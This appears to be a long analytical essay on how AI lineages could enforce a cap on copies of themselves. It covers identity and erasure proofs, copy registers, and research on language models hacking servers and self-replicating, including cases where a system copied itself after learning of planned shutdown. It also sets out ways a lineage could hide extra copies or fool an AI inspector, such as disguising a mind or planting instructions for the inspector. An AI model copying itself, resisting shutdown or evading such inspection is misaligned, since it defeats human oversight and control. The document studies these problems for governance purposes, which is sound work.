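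The agents would still have to lower a compute cap as software improved. If they cut a lineage's allowance whenever it reported a more efficient design, no lineage would report one. They could instead lower everyone's allowance on a fixed schedule. If minds needed a third less compute each year, an allowance of 900 units would fall to 600 after one year and 400 after two, and the population would stay the same. A lineage that improved faster than the schedule would gain room for some extra copies, while one that fell behind would have to shut down copies to comply. If the schedule were much too strict, even lineages that wanted to keep the agreement would have a reason to hide chips.

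## Counting copies: identities, registers and proofs of deletion

A cap on the number of copies could stay the same for decades, unlike a cap on compute, which the parties must lower whenever software improves. To enforce a cap on copies, they would have to count one another's copies, mostly over a network where they see only messages. A lineage will try to look like more minds than it is if it wants more votes or a larger share, and like fewer if it wants to exceed its limit.

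### One party posing as many

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a trusted authority, nobody can reliably stop one party from posing as many, except under conditions he thought no large network could meet.

His model favors honest parties. Everyone communicates by broadcasting messages, and every message arrives. Each honest party presents one identity, such as a cryptographic key with which it signs its messages. The signature keeps others from impersonating it, but a dishonest party can make a thousand keys and sign as a thousand parties. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not complete alone.

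Suppose Ada wants to know whether ten newcomers are really ten separate agents. She could send each one a different random number and ask for text to put before and after it so that a hash function, applied to the whole string, gives a result ending in n zeros. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to find such text is to keep guessing. Each extra zero doubles the expected work. With n = 40, a solver needs about a trillion guesses, while Ada can check the answer with a single calculation. If she sends all ten puzzles at once and sets a deadline that gives one machine just enough time to solve one puzzle, a single machine cannot solve them all.

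She could also send each newcomer a different large file of random data to store, keep a few excerpts herself, and later ask the newcomer for those excerpts. Random data cannot be compressed, so storing ten files takes ten times as much space as storing one.

Both tests measure resources. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest party Ada is willing to admit can pass as ρ parties, rounded down. A lineage with a thousand chips would look the same as a thousand lineages with one chip each. Specialized hardware widens the gap between parties, since chips designed for mining bitcoin compute one common hash function thousands of times faster than general-purpose processors.

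Timing matters even more, because if Ada tests the newcomers one after another, a single machine can solve a puzzle, take a new name and solve the next, without limit. Storage tests handle this better because she can keep asking for new excerpts and expel any identity that fails. But the test must fill most of a party's storage, which leaves little room for anything else unless the data is worth keeping anyway.

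In a large group Ada may not want to test everyone herself, so she might accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. But then q dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like, and fewer than q can do the same if they can pass the original test under extra names. With q = 4, three dishonest lineages need only the combined resources of seven minimal ones. The members must also run their tests at the same time. Otherwise a weak party can present a different name to each group of q members in turn, and among 1,000 honest members with q = 10, it could collect 100 accepted identities.

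Douceur concluded that the parties can do without an authority only if they have nearly equal resources, all test every identity at the same time, and accept an identity only when more parties vouch for it than there are dishonest parties. Ten lineages that already know one another could probably run the tests simultaneously, but nothing suggests that their resources would be equal.

Appointing an authority would not solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must still ensure each party gets exactly one certificate, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so. Governments use birth records, faces and fingerprints to do this for people, but a digital mind has none of these.

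The parties could instead make false identities useless by allotting votes and shares according to compute. A lineage that split into five would then have the same total as before. Similarly, a Bitcoin miner's influence over the shared ledger depends on how much computing it does, not how many accounts it opens. But as in the earlier example of dividing a cap, this rewards lineages for stockpiling machines.

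### Many copies posing as one

A lineage that exceeds a copying cap instead wants several copies to pass as one. Suppose it is allowed 100 copies but runs 300, in groups of three that share a name and a signing key. Douceur did not consider this case, but his model shows why his tests would not help. To expose the three copies behind one name, Ada would need a task that one copy can do and three copies cannot. No such task exists, because two of the copies can stay silent while the third does it. She can show that a lineage has at least a certain amount of computing power, but not that it has no more.

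Some of his reasoning carries over. Ada still sees only messages, and simultaneous demands are still useful because copies acting separately under one name may contradict each other. The parties could require every signed message to refer to the signer's previous one. If two copies then signed messages independently, both might refer to the same predecessor, which would prove that something was wrong. The copies could avoid this by sending everything through a single outlet. That would slow their dealings a little, but they could still think and work in parallel.

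An authority is also less useful against copying than against false identities, because it can issue one certificate per mind but cannot see how many copies use that certificate. Douceur mentions a system that ties each machine to a key built into its hardware, which would stop copies on other machines from signing for themselves. Those copies could still send their work to the machine that holds the key to be signed, and everyone would have to trust whoever issued the keys.

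### Proving that a machine is empty

A resource test can rule out extra copies on a particular machine if it leaves no room for them. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a "proof of secure erasure", in which a device gives a verifier evidence that it has erased its memory during their exchange. Most such proofs fill the memory with meaningless data. The definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires that, at some point in every successful exchange, the device and the verifier hold the same data, equal in size to the device's entire writable memory.

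An inspector sends 80 gigabytes of random data to a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, waits until all of it has arrived, and then asks for it back. If the chip kept even 100 bits of its old contents, it has no room for 100 bits of the new data and must guess them. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2^100, or less than one in 10^30. More computing power would not improve the odds, because random data has no pattern to work out.

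At ten gigabytes a second, filling the 125 terabytes that Hanson assumed for an emulation would take about three and a half hours, and reading it back would take as long again. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares a protocol that erases the whole memory, and has a formal proof of security, with one that needs less computation but erases only a small fraction. Partial erasure would be little use against copies, since a mind might fit in the memory left unerased.

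A device can cheat by passing the inspector's data to a second computer, leaving the mind where it was and fetching the data back when the inspector asks for it. Most earlier methods therefore assumed that the device was cut off from any network. Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols that they proved secure even when the device has such a helper, as long as communication between the two is fairly slow. If the inspector asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data and allows a microsecond for each answer, a helper more than 150 metres away could not contribute, because its reply would have to travel faster than light. Chips that prove their location by replying quickly rely on the same limit. In a data centre the helper might be in the next rack, so inspectors would have to test the whole building at once.

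Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the tested device at the time of the test, so other parties cannot use it to rule out copies elsewhere. If the owner saved the mind on another drive an hour earlier, the device will pass without any cheating and the mind will survive. A copy could also survive in any memory that the inspector does not know about.

Such proofs could still help at declared sites. A site with 100 registered copies could save them, erase all its machines at the same time and reload the 100 while inspectors watched. This would remove any undeclared copies until somebody brought them back from storage elsewhere. A limit on incoming data could delay their return.

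### Quantum programs and certified deletion

Anyone can duplicate ordinary data, but physicists proved in 1982 that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Cryptographers have since looked for ways to use this rule to prevent copying or prove deletion.

In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam designed a form of encryption with certified deletion. It uses qubits, which are quantum systems that can each store a 0 or a 1. The sender can prepare a qubit in either of two ways, called upright and diagonal here. Measuring it the matching way gives the stored bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

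The sender puts the bits needed to unlock the message in upright qubits and mixes in diagonal ones that hold random check bits. The recipient does not yet know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit diagonally and reports the results, and the sender compares the check bits with a private record. Someone who had measured every qubit upright to keep the message would get each check bit right only half the time, and with 100 check bits would pass less than once in 10^30 attempts. After an honest deletion, nobody can recover the message, even with the key.

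The certificate applies only to an encrypted file that the recipient has not opened. A host that decrypts a mind to run it can save the result as ordinary data. The certificate would be useful to a lineage that had left an encrypted backup with a neighbour and wanted it destroyed, but under a copying cap the neighbours need assurance about the lineage, which still has the original.

Copy protection is more ambitious, because it would let someone run a program without being able to duplicate it. Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009 that part of the program could be a quantum state that survives each use but that nobody could turn into two working copies. This cannot protect a program whose workings users can deduce from its answers, because they could write their own version. In 2021 Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that some programs are impossible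 to protect even though users cannot deduce how they work. Nobody knows whether a mind could be protected, but developers already train small AI models to imitate larger ones from their answers, which is a reason for doubt.

Running a whole mind in this form would also take a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The protection would begin only once the mind was in quantum form. Today's AI models are ordinary data, and an emulation would presumably start as an ordinary scan, so whoever holds the file could copy it before converting it. The other parties would have to supervise the creation of every new mind or trust its maker to have destroyed the original, because erasure proofs cannot show that the maker did so.

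### Whether the mathematics still holds

Several of these methods depend on a calculation being too slow for anyone to carry out. AI systems overturned or weakened some such assumptions in 2026, but most of the methods are still sound.

| Method | What it depends on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing puzzles | Hash functions having no shortcut | No known practical attack |
| Storage tests, and erasure by random data | Random data being impossible to compress | Unaffected |
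| Broadbent and Islam's certified deletion | Quantum physics | Unaffected |
| Copy protection | Usually lattice problems and methods of scrambling programs | Depends on the type of lattice |
| Signatures on a register | The signature scheme | Older schemes may need replacing |

OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, notes that others have used the refutation to attack some lattice problems in "slightly subexponential" time on ordinary computers. That can still be impractically slow. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than 2^n, but at n = 1,024 it is about 2^102. Hash puzzles are probably safe from this approach, because rewriting one as a 3-SAT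 problem takes many thousands of variables, and guessing is likely to be faster.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location can be extremely hard. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption more efficient. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, its running time is n^O(log n), which grows much more slowly than an exponential function.

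The formula leaves out factors that are enormous in practice. CIRG found that breaking even the smallest versions of the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only when n is extremely large, whereas standardized schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024. According to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the other three papers Anthropic released support the security of lattice encryption. Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, so designers of copy protection now have a good reason to prefer them. The scrambling methods remain a weak point because the versions meant to resist quantum computers depend on newer and less tested assumptions.

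On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods, but they said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which is another reason to think the puzzles are safe.

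Signatures are a more urgent concern for a register of minds, because anyone who could forge the registrar's signature could create as many registered copies as they liked. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. A new register could use those methods from the start. CIRG also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace.

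### Registering copies as they are made

With a register, owners declare each copy when they make it, so no one has to deduce the number of minds from messages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed one as part of a larger scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The register would record every AI agent as a legal object that belongs to an identified person or company.

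Software attached to an agent would check the owner's written policy before the agent could copy itself. The policy would state how many copies the agent may make, for what purpose and on which machines, and whether those copies may make more. The register would then list each copy as a child of the agent that made it and give the copy a credential that expires. A copy could never have more authority than its parent, and cancelling the parent's credential would cancel the credentials of all its descendants. Anyone administering a cap could use the resulting family tree to find the size of each lineage.

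An unregistered copy would have no valid credential, so banks, airlines and other participating businesses would refuse to deal with it. Registered agents would also need approval to buy computing power or data, up to a spending limit, which would make it harder for them to support a hidden copy. The owner could be liable for whatever an unregistered copy did, and registered agents might have to report any unregistered copies they met.

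Blycha and colleagues concede that none of this stops someone from copying an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto hardware outside the system. They claim only that the system would reduce what such a copy could obtain from participants, and that this benefit would grow with the share of agents on the register. They are running simulations to measure the benefit but have no results yet.

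As with a trade ban, a registered copy could still present a hidden copy's work as its own. The attached software is supposed to block dealings on behalf of an unregistered copy, but it can only block those it detects.

This register would rely on a central authority, since a government would either run it or accredit an independent registrar that answered to a court or regulator. It would also exclude agents set up to act on their own behalf, which matter most here, because every agent must have an identified legal owner. Blycha and colleagues say the design could accommodate agents with legal duties of their own if the law came to recognize them, but until then a lineage that owned itself would be in the same position as a stolen copy.

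Independent lineages could keep their own register. For example, ten founding lineages could each hold a copy of the register and accept a new entry only after seven of the ten had signed it. Nobody could gain votes by inventing identities, because the ten voters are known. But if an eleventh lineage asked to join, the founders would have to decide whether it was really new or belonged to one of them.

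### Copies that need to trade

A limit on stored copies looks unenforceable because a one-terabyte file fits on a fingernail-sized memory card.

Running copies are easier to limit if they need something from others. The parties could refuse to trade with minds that have no credential, and also limit the sales made under each credential. Suppose a lineage has 100 registered copies, and each copy's credential can sign for up to 200 hours of paid work a month, or 20,000 hours in total. If the lineage secretly runs 300 copies, it could do 60,000 hours of work but still sell only 20,000. The parties would not need to know how many copies shared each credential, because the extra copies would add no paid hours.

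The lineage could get around this by putting three copies on each job and charging more for better work. A limit on income would close that loophole, but it would also penalize honest lineages that had become more skilful. Neither limit would restrain a lineage that used its hidden copies for its own projects. If it also had enough chips and its own source of electricity, it could do without credentials, and the other lineages would have to find its machines.

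## What present AI agents do: copying themselves and sharing a limited resource

A lineage must be able to start new copies to exceed a cap, and the cap will hold only if members of the group hold back when they could take more. Researchers have tested present AI systems for self-copying and restraint, usually separately. Some ask a system to set up a working copy of itself, while others give several AI agents a shared resource that regrows and see whether they use it up.

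### Making a copy

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, sets a fairly strict standard for self-replication. Without human help, an AI system must create a running copy of itself, with the same abilities, on another machine it has access to, and the copy must keep working if the original stops. The definition excludes models that people can reach only through a company's servers, because the company could switch off the original and the copy together. The tests mainly used open-weight models.

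Of the 32 systems tested, 11 copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each did so seven times. A model small enough to run on a good home computer did so three times. With only ten trials, seven successes are plausible for any true success rate from about 40% to 89%. A system that could copy itself one time in ten would fail all ten trials 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that failed may be able to copy themselves.

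OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models in 2024 and early 2025 and reported that the models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues think those models did poorly because the software connecting them to a computer didn't bring out their full ability. The tasks also differed. The Fudan systems received credentials for the machine they were to copy themselves to, whereas OpenAI's tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

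The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately scores the steps a model would need to complete to copy itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in under 5% of attempts at 11 simplified tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a model on a new machine and keeping it there. AISI thought models were still unlikely to replicate under real conditions. It warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet or would try to.

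Air, Volkov and colleagues combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Each system had to break into a deliberately insecure server and leave a working copy there. Many runs ended early because the model refused. The published success rates exclude these runs, but the last column below includes them.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
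|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This is not self-replication by the Fudan definition, but it measures the skills self-replication would need. Those skills improved greatly in the Claude family in nine months.

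The copies could also copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of first-generation attempts, 9% of second-generation attempts and 6% of third-generation attempts, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it and its copies had spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had supplied all three servers and ended the experiment at that point.

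A population of copies can grow despite a low success rate if each copy can keep trying. For the population to grow, each copy must produce, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. That takes 17 attempts at a 6% success rate and four at 33%. Finding copies quickly therefore helps even when it is too late to prevent the first few.

Real servers are better defended than these were. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought self-replication was probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords, but saw it as a warning of where those threats are heading.

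### Smaller models and cheaper machines

The newest laboratory evaluation, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models can complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

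Zhou and Freeman are concerned about cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A population of agents spread across these devices would have no central point where anyone could turn it off, though it might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would still double ten times in a month, whereas the cheat in the earlier example needed ten months to reach breakout.

Critics object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the tests were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps. If the controlling model ran elsewhere, the copies did not meet the Fudan requirement that a copy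 survive without the original. The objection is fair for now, but Anthropic's claim was about the coming months.

Hardware may slow such a population more than skill does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a small model ran across 15 television boxes. At that rate, a lineage of 1,000 copies would need to take over and keep 15,000 boxes. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Hintze similarly argues that large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, at least until hardware and software improve.

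Hintze also studied whether copying would let models evolve. A model that duplicates its own file makes no errors, so its descendants have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Exact copying therefore preserves a lineage's values, whether restrained or reckless, just as error correction would. To get inherited differences, he used tiny models that each wrote out a program for training their offspring. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every error in the rest was fatal. Errors survived only after he added text that did nothing.

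### Copying that nobody asked for

These evaluations mostly tell the system to replicate, so they measure ability. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory instead gave agents a reason to replicate, without mentioning replication in the instructions. Each agent was told to keep an online service running on a shared group of machines, where resources were short and an automatic process kept shutting the service's instances down. A good solution was to start the service again separately, where the process would not shut it down.

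Of 21 model variants, 11 tried to run more than three instances in at least some trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of its trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. Much of this copying was useless because many agents kept adding instances in the same place and losing them again. Only seven variants found the good solution, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found it 70% of the time.

Starting more instances is a normal way to keep a service running, and the agents had permission to manage that service, so the results are poor evidence that AI systems want to reproduce. They better illustrate how an agent might break a cap without meaning to cheat. An agent focused only on finishing its job may take more machines than it needs, even after learning that machines are scarce.

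Letting the models reason before acting seemed to reduce the rate of excessive copying, which fell from 70% to 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 70% to 40% for Qwen3-32B. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models copying themselves spontaneously. Pan and colleagues at Fudan describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself first. The two findings are compatible because the Fudan team had built the scenario to see whether this would happen.

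The refusals in the table suggest that training can also restrain agents. GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time, apparently because its developer had trained it to. None of the models of self-enforcing treaties includes parties trained to refuse. But AISI notes that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply, and a lineage that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to remove them.

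### Five agents and a lake

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues created GovSim in 2024 to test whether agents would restrain themselves as a group. Five agents, all running the same language model, share a lake of fish for up to twelve simulated months. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk before fishing again. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river that factories pollute.

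According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 units are left. Five agents can take 10 units each every month, because the 50 they leave will grow back to 100. Each agent then catches 120 units over a year, compared with only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

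Suppose that four agents each take 10 units of fish a month and the fifth takes 11. The lake refills to 98 units after the first month, then to 94, 86, 70 and 38, and in the sixth month there are too few fish for all five to take their usual catch. The shortfall more than doubles each month, much as a hidden population of copies would grow. The other four could save the lake by taking a little less, but then the fifth would have gained from overfishing.

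Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of its runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. The agents overfished more when they could not talk to each other, and did better when the researchers added a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as they planned to.

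The hint seems to have made up for weak reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that large models sustained the resource with or without the hint, while small models failed without it. It also found that in mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave similarly. Models have since become far better at this sort of calculation, so the 2024 survival rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

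Better reasoning does not guarantee restraint, because it can also show an agent that it would gain by free riding. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found signs of this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), using a public-goods game. Each agent chose how much to put into a common pot, which grew and was then divided equally regardless of who contributed. Agents could also choose to play in a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Some ordinary models kept contributions high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate. This is compatible with the Shanghai results, which might suggest the opposite, because thinking ahead shows an agent both that a fourth instance of its service is pointless and that a contribution to the pot costs more than it brings back.

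Larger groups may do worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), language models wrote strategies as programs, which then played against one another in large numbers. When the models were told to put individual gain first, newer ones tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones. In simulations where users switched to whichever agents earned most, populations risked settling into poor outcomes, especially when they were large or had less to gain from cooperating. Barrett also expected large groups to have trouble, but most of all where there was much to gain.

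### Writing rules and voting on them

In most of these games, the agents can only fish and talk. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents who fish the same lake can also discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. The experiment has three levels of scarcity. At the middle level, the lake can only just support all five agents, and at the harshest it cannot support them all.

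The agents readily wrote laws to remove members, including laws that would have saved the group, but almost never passed them. They failed at an earlier stage than the one Barrett worried about, where countries have agreed on a punishment but refuse to carry it out.

This does not necessarily mean that they would be lenient with a cheat. Expelling someone because there is too little food is different from expelling someone for stealing it, and voting against expulsion in the first case may be decent behaviour. The researchers also found that they could steer how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others. The votes may therefore depend heavily on instructions, and a lineage's owner could write instructions that favoured it.

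In the original GovSim study, researchers also added a newcomer, told to maximize its own profit, to groups that had learned to fish sustainably. The groups then survived less often, although the original members sometimes persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The mackerel states had much less success persuading their newcomers, but those newcomers had fleets, voters and their own claim to the fish.

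### What a simulated lake leaves out

Agents in these games are often unusually similar. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used a single model, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama-3.3-70B, for each team of three or five agents so that differences in ability would not create leaders and followers. Such teams are therefore a reasonable guide to how copies within one lineage would behave. Rival lineages with different training might find it harder to predict one another, but few experiments have mixed models.

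GovSim's agents also learn how much everyone caught, so an agent that cheats can't hide its catch, even if it hides its plans. The games therefore provide little evidence about hidden copies, which are the main difficulty for a copying cap. Losing simulated fish also doesn't deprive an agent of anything it needs to keep running.

A collapse is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the group could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore calculates how a planner would use the same resource, and how self-interested agents would use it depending on how much they value later supplies. The comparison separates agents that act selfishly from agents that take so much that they harm themselves. An experiment on copying would need the same calculations, because a population can outgrow its resources by miscalculating as well as by cheating.

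### Agents that have offspring

A few simulations let agents reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents gather energy and can reproduce once they hold about 150 units. Most reproduced soon after reaching that minimum, though some saved more first. With plentiful resources, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. The researchers had switched off attacking and sharing for this test, so the agents had little reason to hold back and no way to make others hold back.

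In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), an agent that proposes reproduction gives up 6 units of food and 3 tokens, and a partner that accepts gives up 12 units of food and 5 tokens. The offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' traits, with mutations. Food was easy to get, however, so the difficulty was in finding a partner rather than in sharing a limited supply.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) starts with eight agents that can have offspring, and the researchers can choose whether each agent sees the others' moral types. A similar setting could make a rival's copies visible in one version of a game and hidden in another. No published experiment seems to let agents agree on a limit to their numbers, break it in secret and punish one another for doing so.

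### The missing experiment

Such an experiment could use the ten lineages from the earlier example, with the same payoffs: 100 each per round under the cap, 50 more for a lineage that cheats alone, and 60 each if the cap collapses. In each round, a lineage could add copies openly, add them secretly at a higher price, pay to inspect another lineage, or pay to punish one. The game would have a 5% chance of ending after each round, so no lineage could plan around a known final round.

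The deterrence condition can be tested by varying how fast the gain from hidden copies grows. Suppose the other agents have a 20% chance of finding hidden copies each round and permanently abandon the cap if they do. A lineage whose hidden gain doubles every six rounds can expect to gain about 340 by cheating and lose about 630, so it should comply. If its gain doubles every round, the expected gain has no limit, so it should cheat. If agents cheated equally often in both versions, they would not be following this calculation, but something else, perhaps habits from their training.

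A further version would add a referee that inspects and punishes by itself, with the same 20% chance of finding hidden copies. If cheating were just as common with the referee, the main difficulty would be detection, and a central authority would not help much. If cheating fell sharply, the difficulty would be getting equals to punish each other. Existing experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations, although the dispute over whether a cap needs a singleton depends largely on which is right.

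The copies should be separate running instances that make their own decisions, rather than numbers in a table. A hidden copy could then inform on its own lineage, which would test whether copies defect less often than Biopreparat's employees did. Other versions could use ten different models instead of one, or add an eleventh lineage with no share of the cap.

Agents in one group influence one another, so researchers would have to count each group as a single observation. To have a good chance of distinguishing a cap that survives in 50% of groups from one that survives in 80%, they would need about 40 groups for each version. Running real copies would take a lot of computing time, though small models would reduce it. The researchers could also make the consequences more serious by using processing time as the resource, so that a lineage that lost copies would have less time to think. They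 would need to isolate the machines, as Hintze did by running his replicators without network access.

Even with isolation, the agents might recognize the game as a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own evaluations and found a few cases in which models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. A lineage that kept to the cap because it recognized the test might exceed it outside the laboratory.

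## Enforcement by the agents themselves: inspectors, treaty bots and illegal copies

The agents in these experiments could talk, vote and sometimes fine one another, much as people can. Digital minds might also do things that no human inspector can, such as completely forgetting what they have seen. That could make arms control agreements easier to reach. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of how AI agents could keep states to their agreements, points out that monitoring strict enough to reassure a rival can also expose a country's secrets, which has hindered past agreements.

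### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a party's private hardware, report whether anything criminal was happening there, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so that every party could check how it worked. Under a copying cap, it might report only whether the site was running more copies than its owner had declared.

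The inspected party has to believe that the inspector will forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, analyse games in which a player can take a pill that erases chosen memories. Normally, someone selling secret information can't let a buyer examine it first, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. A buyer with the pill can look, decide, and forget what he saw if he turns the offer down. In the model, the other players can see him take the pill. Software could pretend to forget while keeping a hidden copy of its memories, so Schlegel and Sun would rely on special hardware to prevent that.

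*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype. Its auditing program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor signs a statement of which program it is running, so both parties can confirm that it matches the published code. The program uses a language model to examine one party's files and answers the other's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The prototype uses an outside model, such as GPT or Gemini, so the inspected party must trust the model's provider with some of its data. A small model could run inside the sealed environment instead, but it would reason less well. The auditing program keeps no memory of the session, but it produces a log of its reasoning that only the inspected party can decrypt. A lineage accused of cheating could use the log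 to defend itself.

With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

A one-terabyte mind contains eight trillion bits, so smuggling it out this way would take 100 billion sessions. But a 256-bit cryptographic key could leak in four sessions, so a lineage should change its keys between inspections.

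Rowstron tried the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The prototype checked, for example, whether the code implemented the system the paper described, and it also detected when it had been given the wrong code. Finding a disguised mind would be much harder. An owner could plant instructions in the files telling the inspector to ignore what it finds. The design can't block such instructions, but it records every file the inspector reads, so the owner could not later deny having planted them.

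An inspector also sees only the hardware that its host shows it. The prototype fixes the list of files at the start, which stops an owner from swapping files midway but not from leaving some out. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* suggests an auditor that asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and perhaps one day robots that visit offices and interview employees. Such an auditor might notice that a site's electricity bill covers 1,000 machines when its owner has opened only 800 to inspection. It would still miss a hidden facility with its own power supply, so the parties would have to keep searching for such facilities from outside.

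### Building an enforcer that rivals can trust

A treaty bot is an AI that the parties to an agreement build to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman think treaty bots could handle terms that depend too much on judgement for an ordinary contract, though many of these tasks would need an AI at least as capable as a person. Under a copying cap, a bot might have to decide whether a mind working on ten jobs in parallel counts as one copy or ten.

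They describe two ways for distrustful parties to build a treaty bot. The parties can build it together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled party can design it and the more skilled party can check it. This makes a hidden trap less likely, but the less skilled party may be unable to build a good enough bot.

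Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy, the three lineages from the earlier example, have agreed on a cap of 1,000 copies, with 450 for Ada, the best programmer, 350 for Ben, and 200 for Cy, the worst. Each first lists its machines and the copies running on them. It publishes only a hash of the list, which keeps the contents private but lets inspectors detect any later change. When an inspector arrives, the lineage hands over the list and the inspector checks it against the hash.

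If all three build the inspector together, Ada could make it skip machines that send a certain signal, and Cy would probably never find out. If Cy designs it alone, Ada can check his design and find any trap he has set for her, but she has no reason to tell him about weaknesses she discovers. For example, his inspector may not recognize a mind that she has disguised as a weather simulation. Because the code is public, she can run the inspector at home and keep changing the disguise until it works. If Ben designs it, Cy could rely on the rivalry between Ben and Ada to expose any traps, as long as they didn't collude, but Ada could still keep useful weaknesses to herself.

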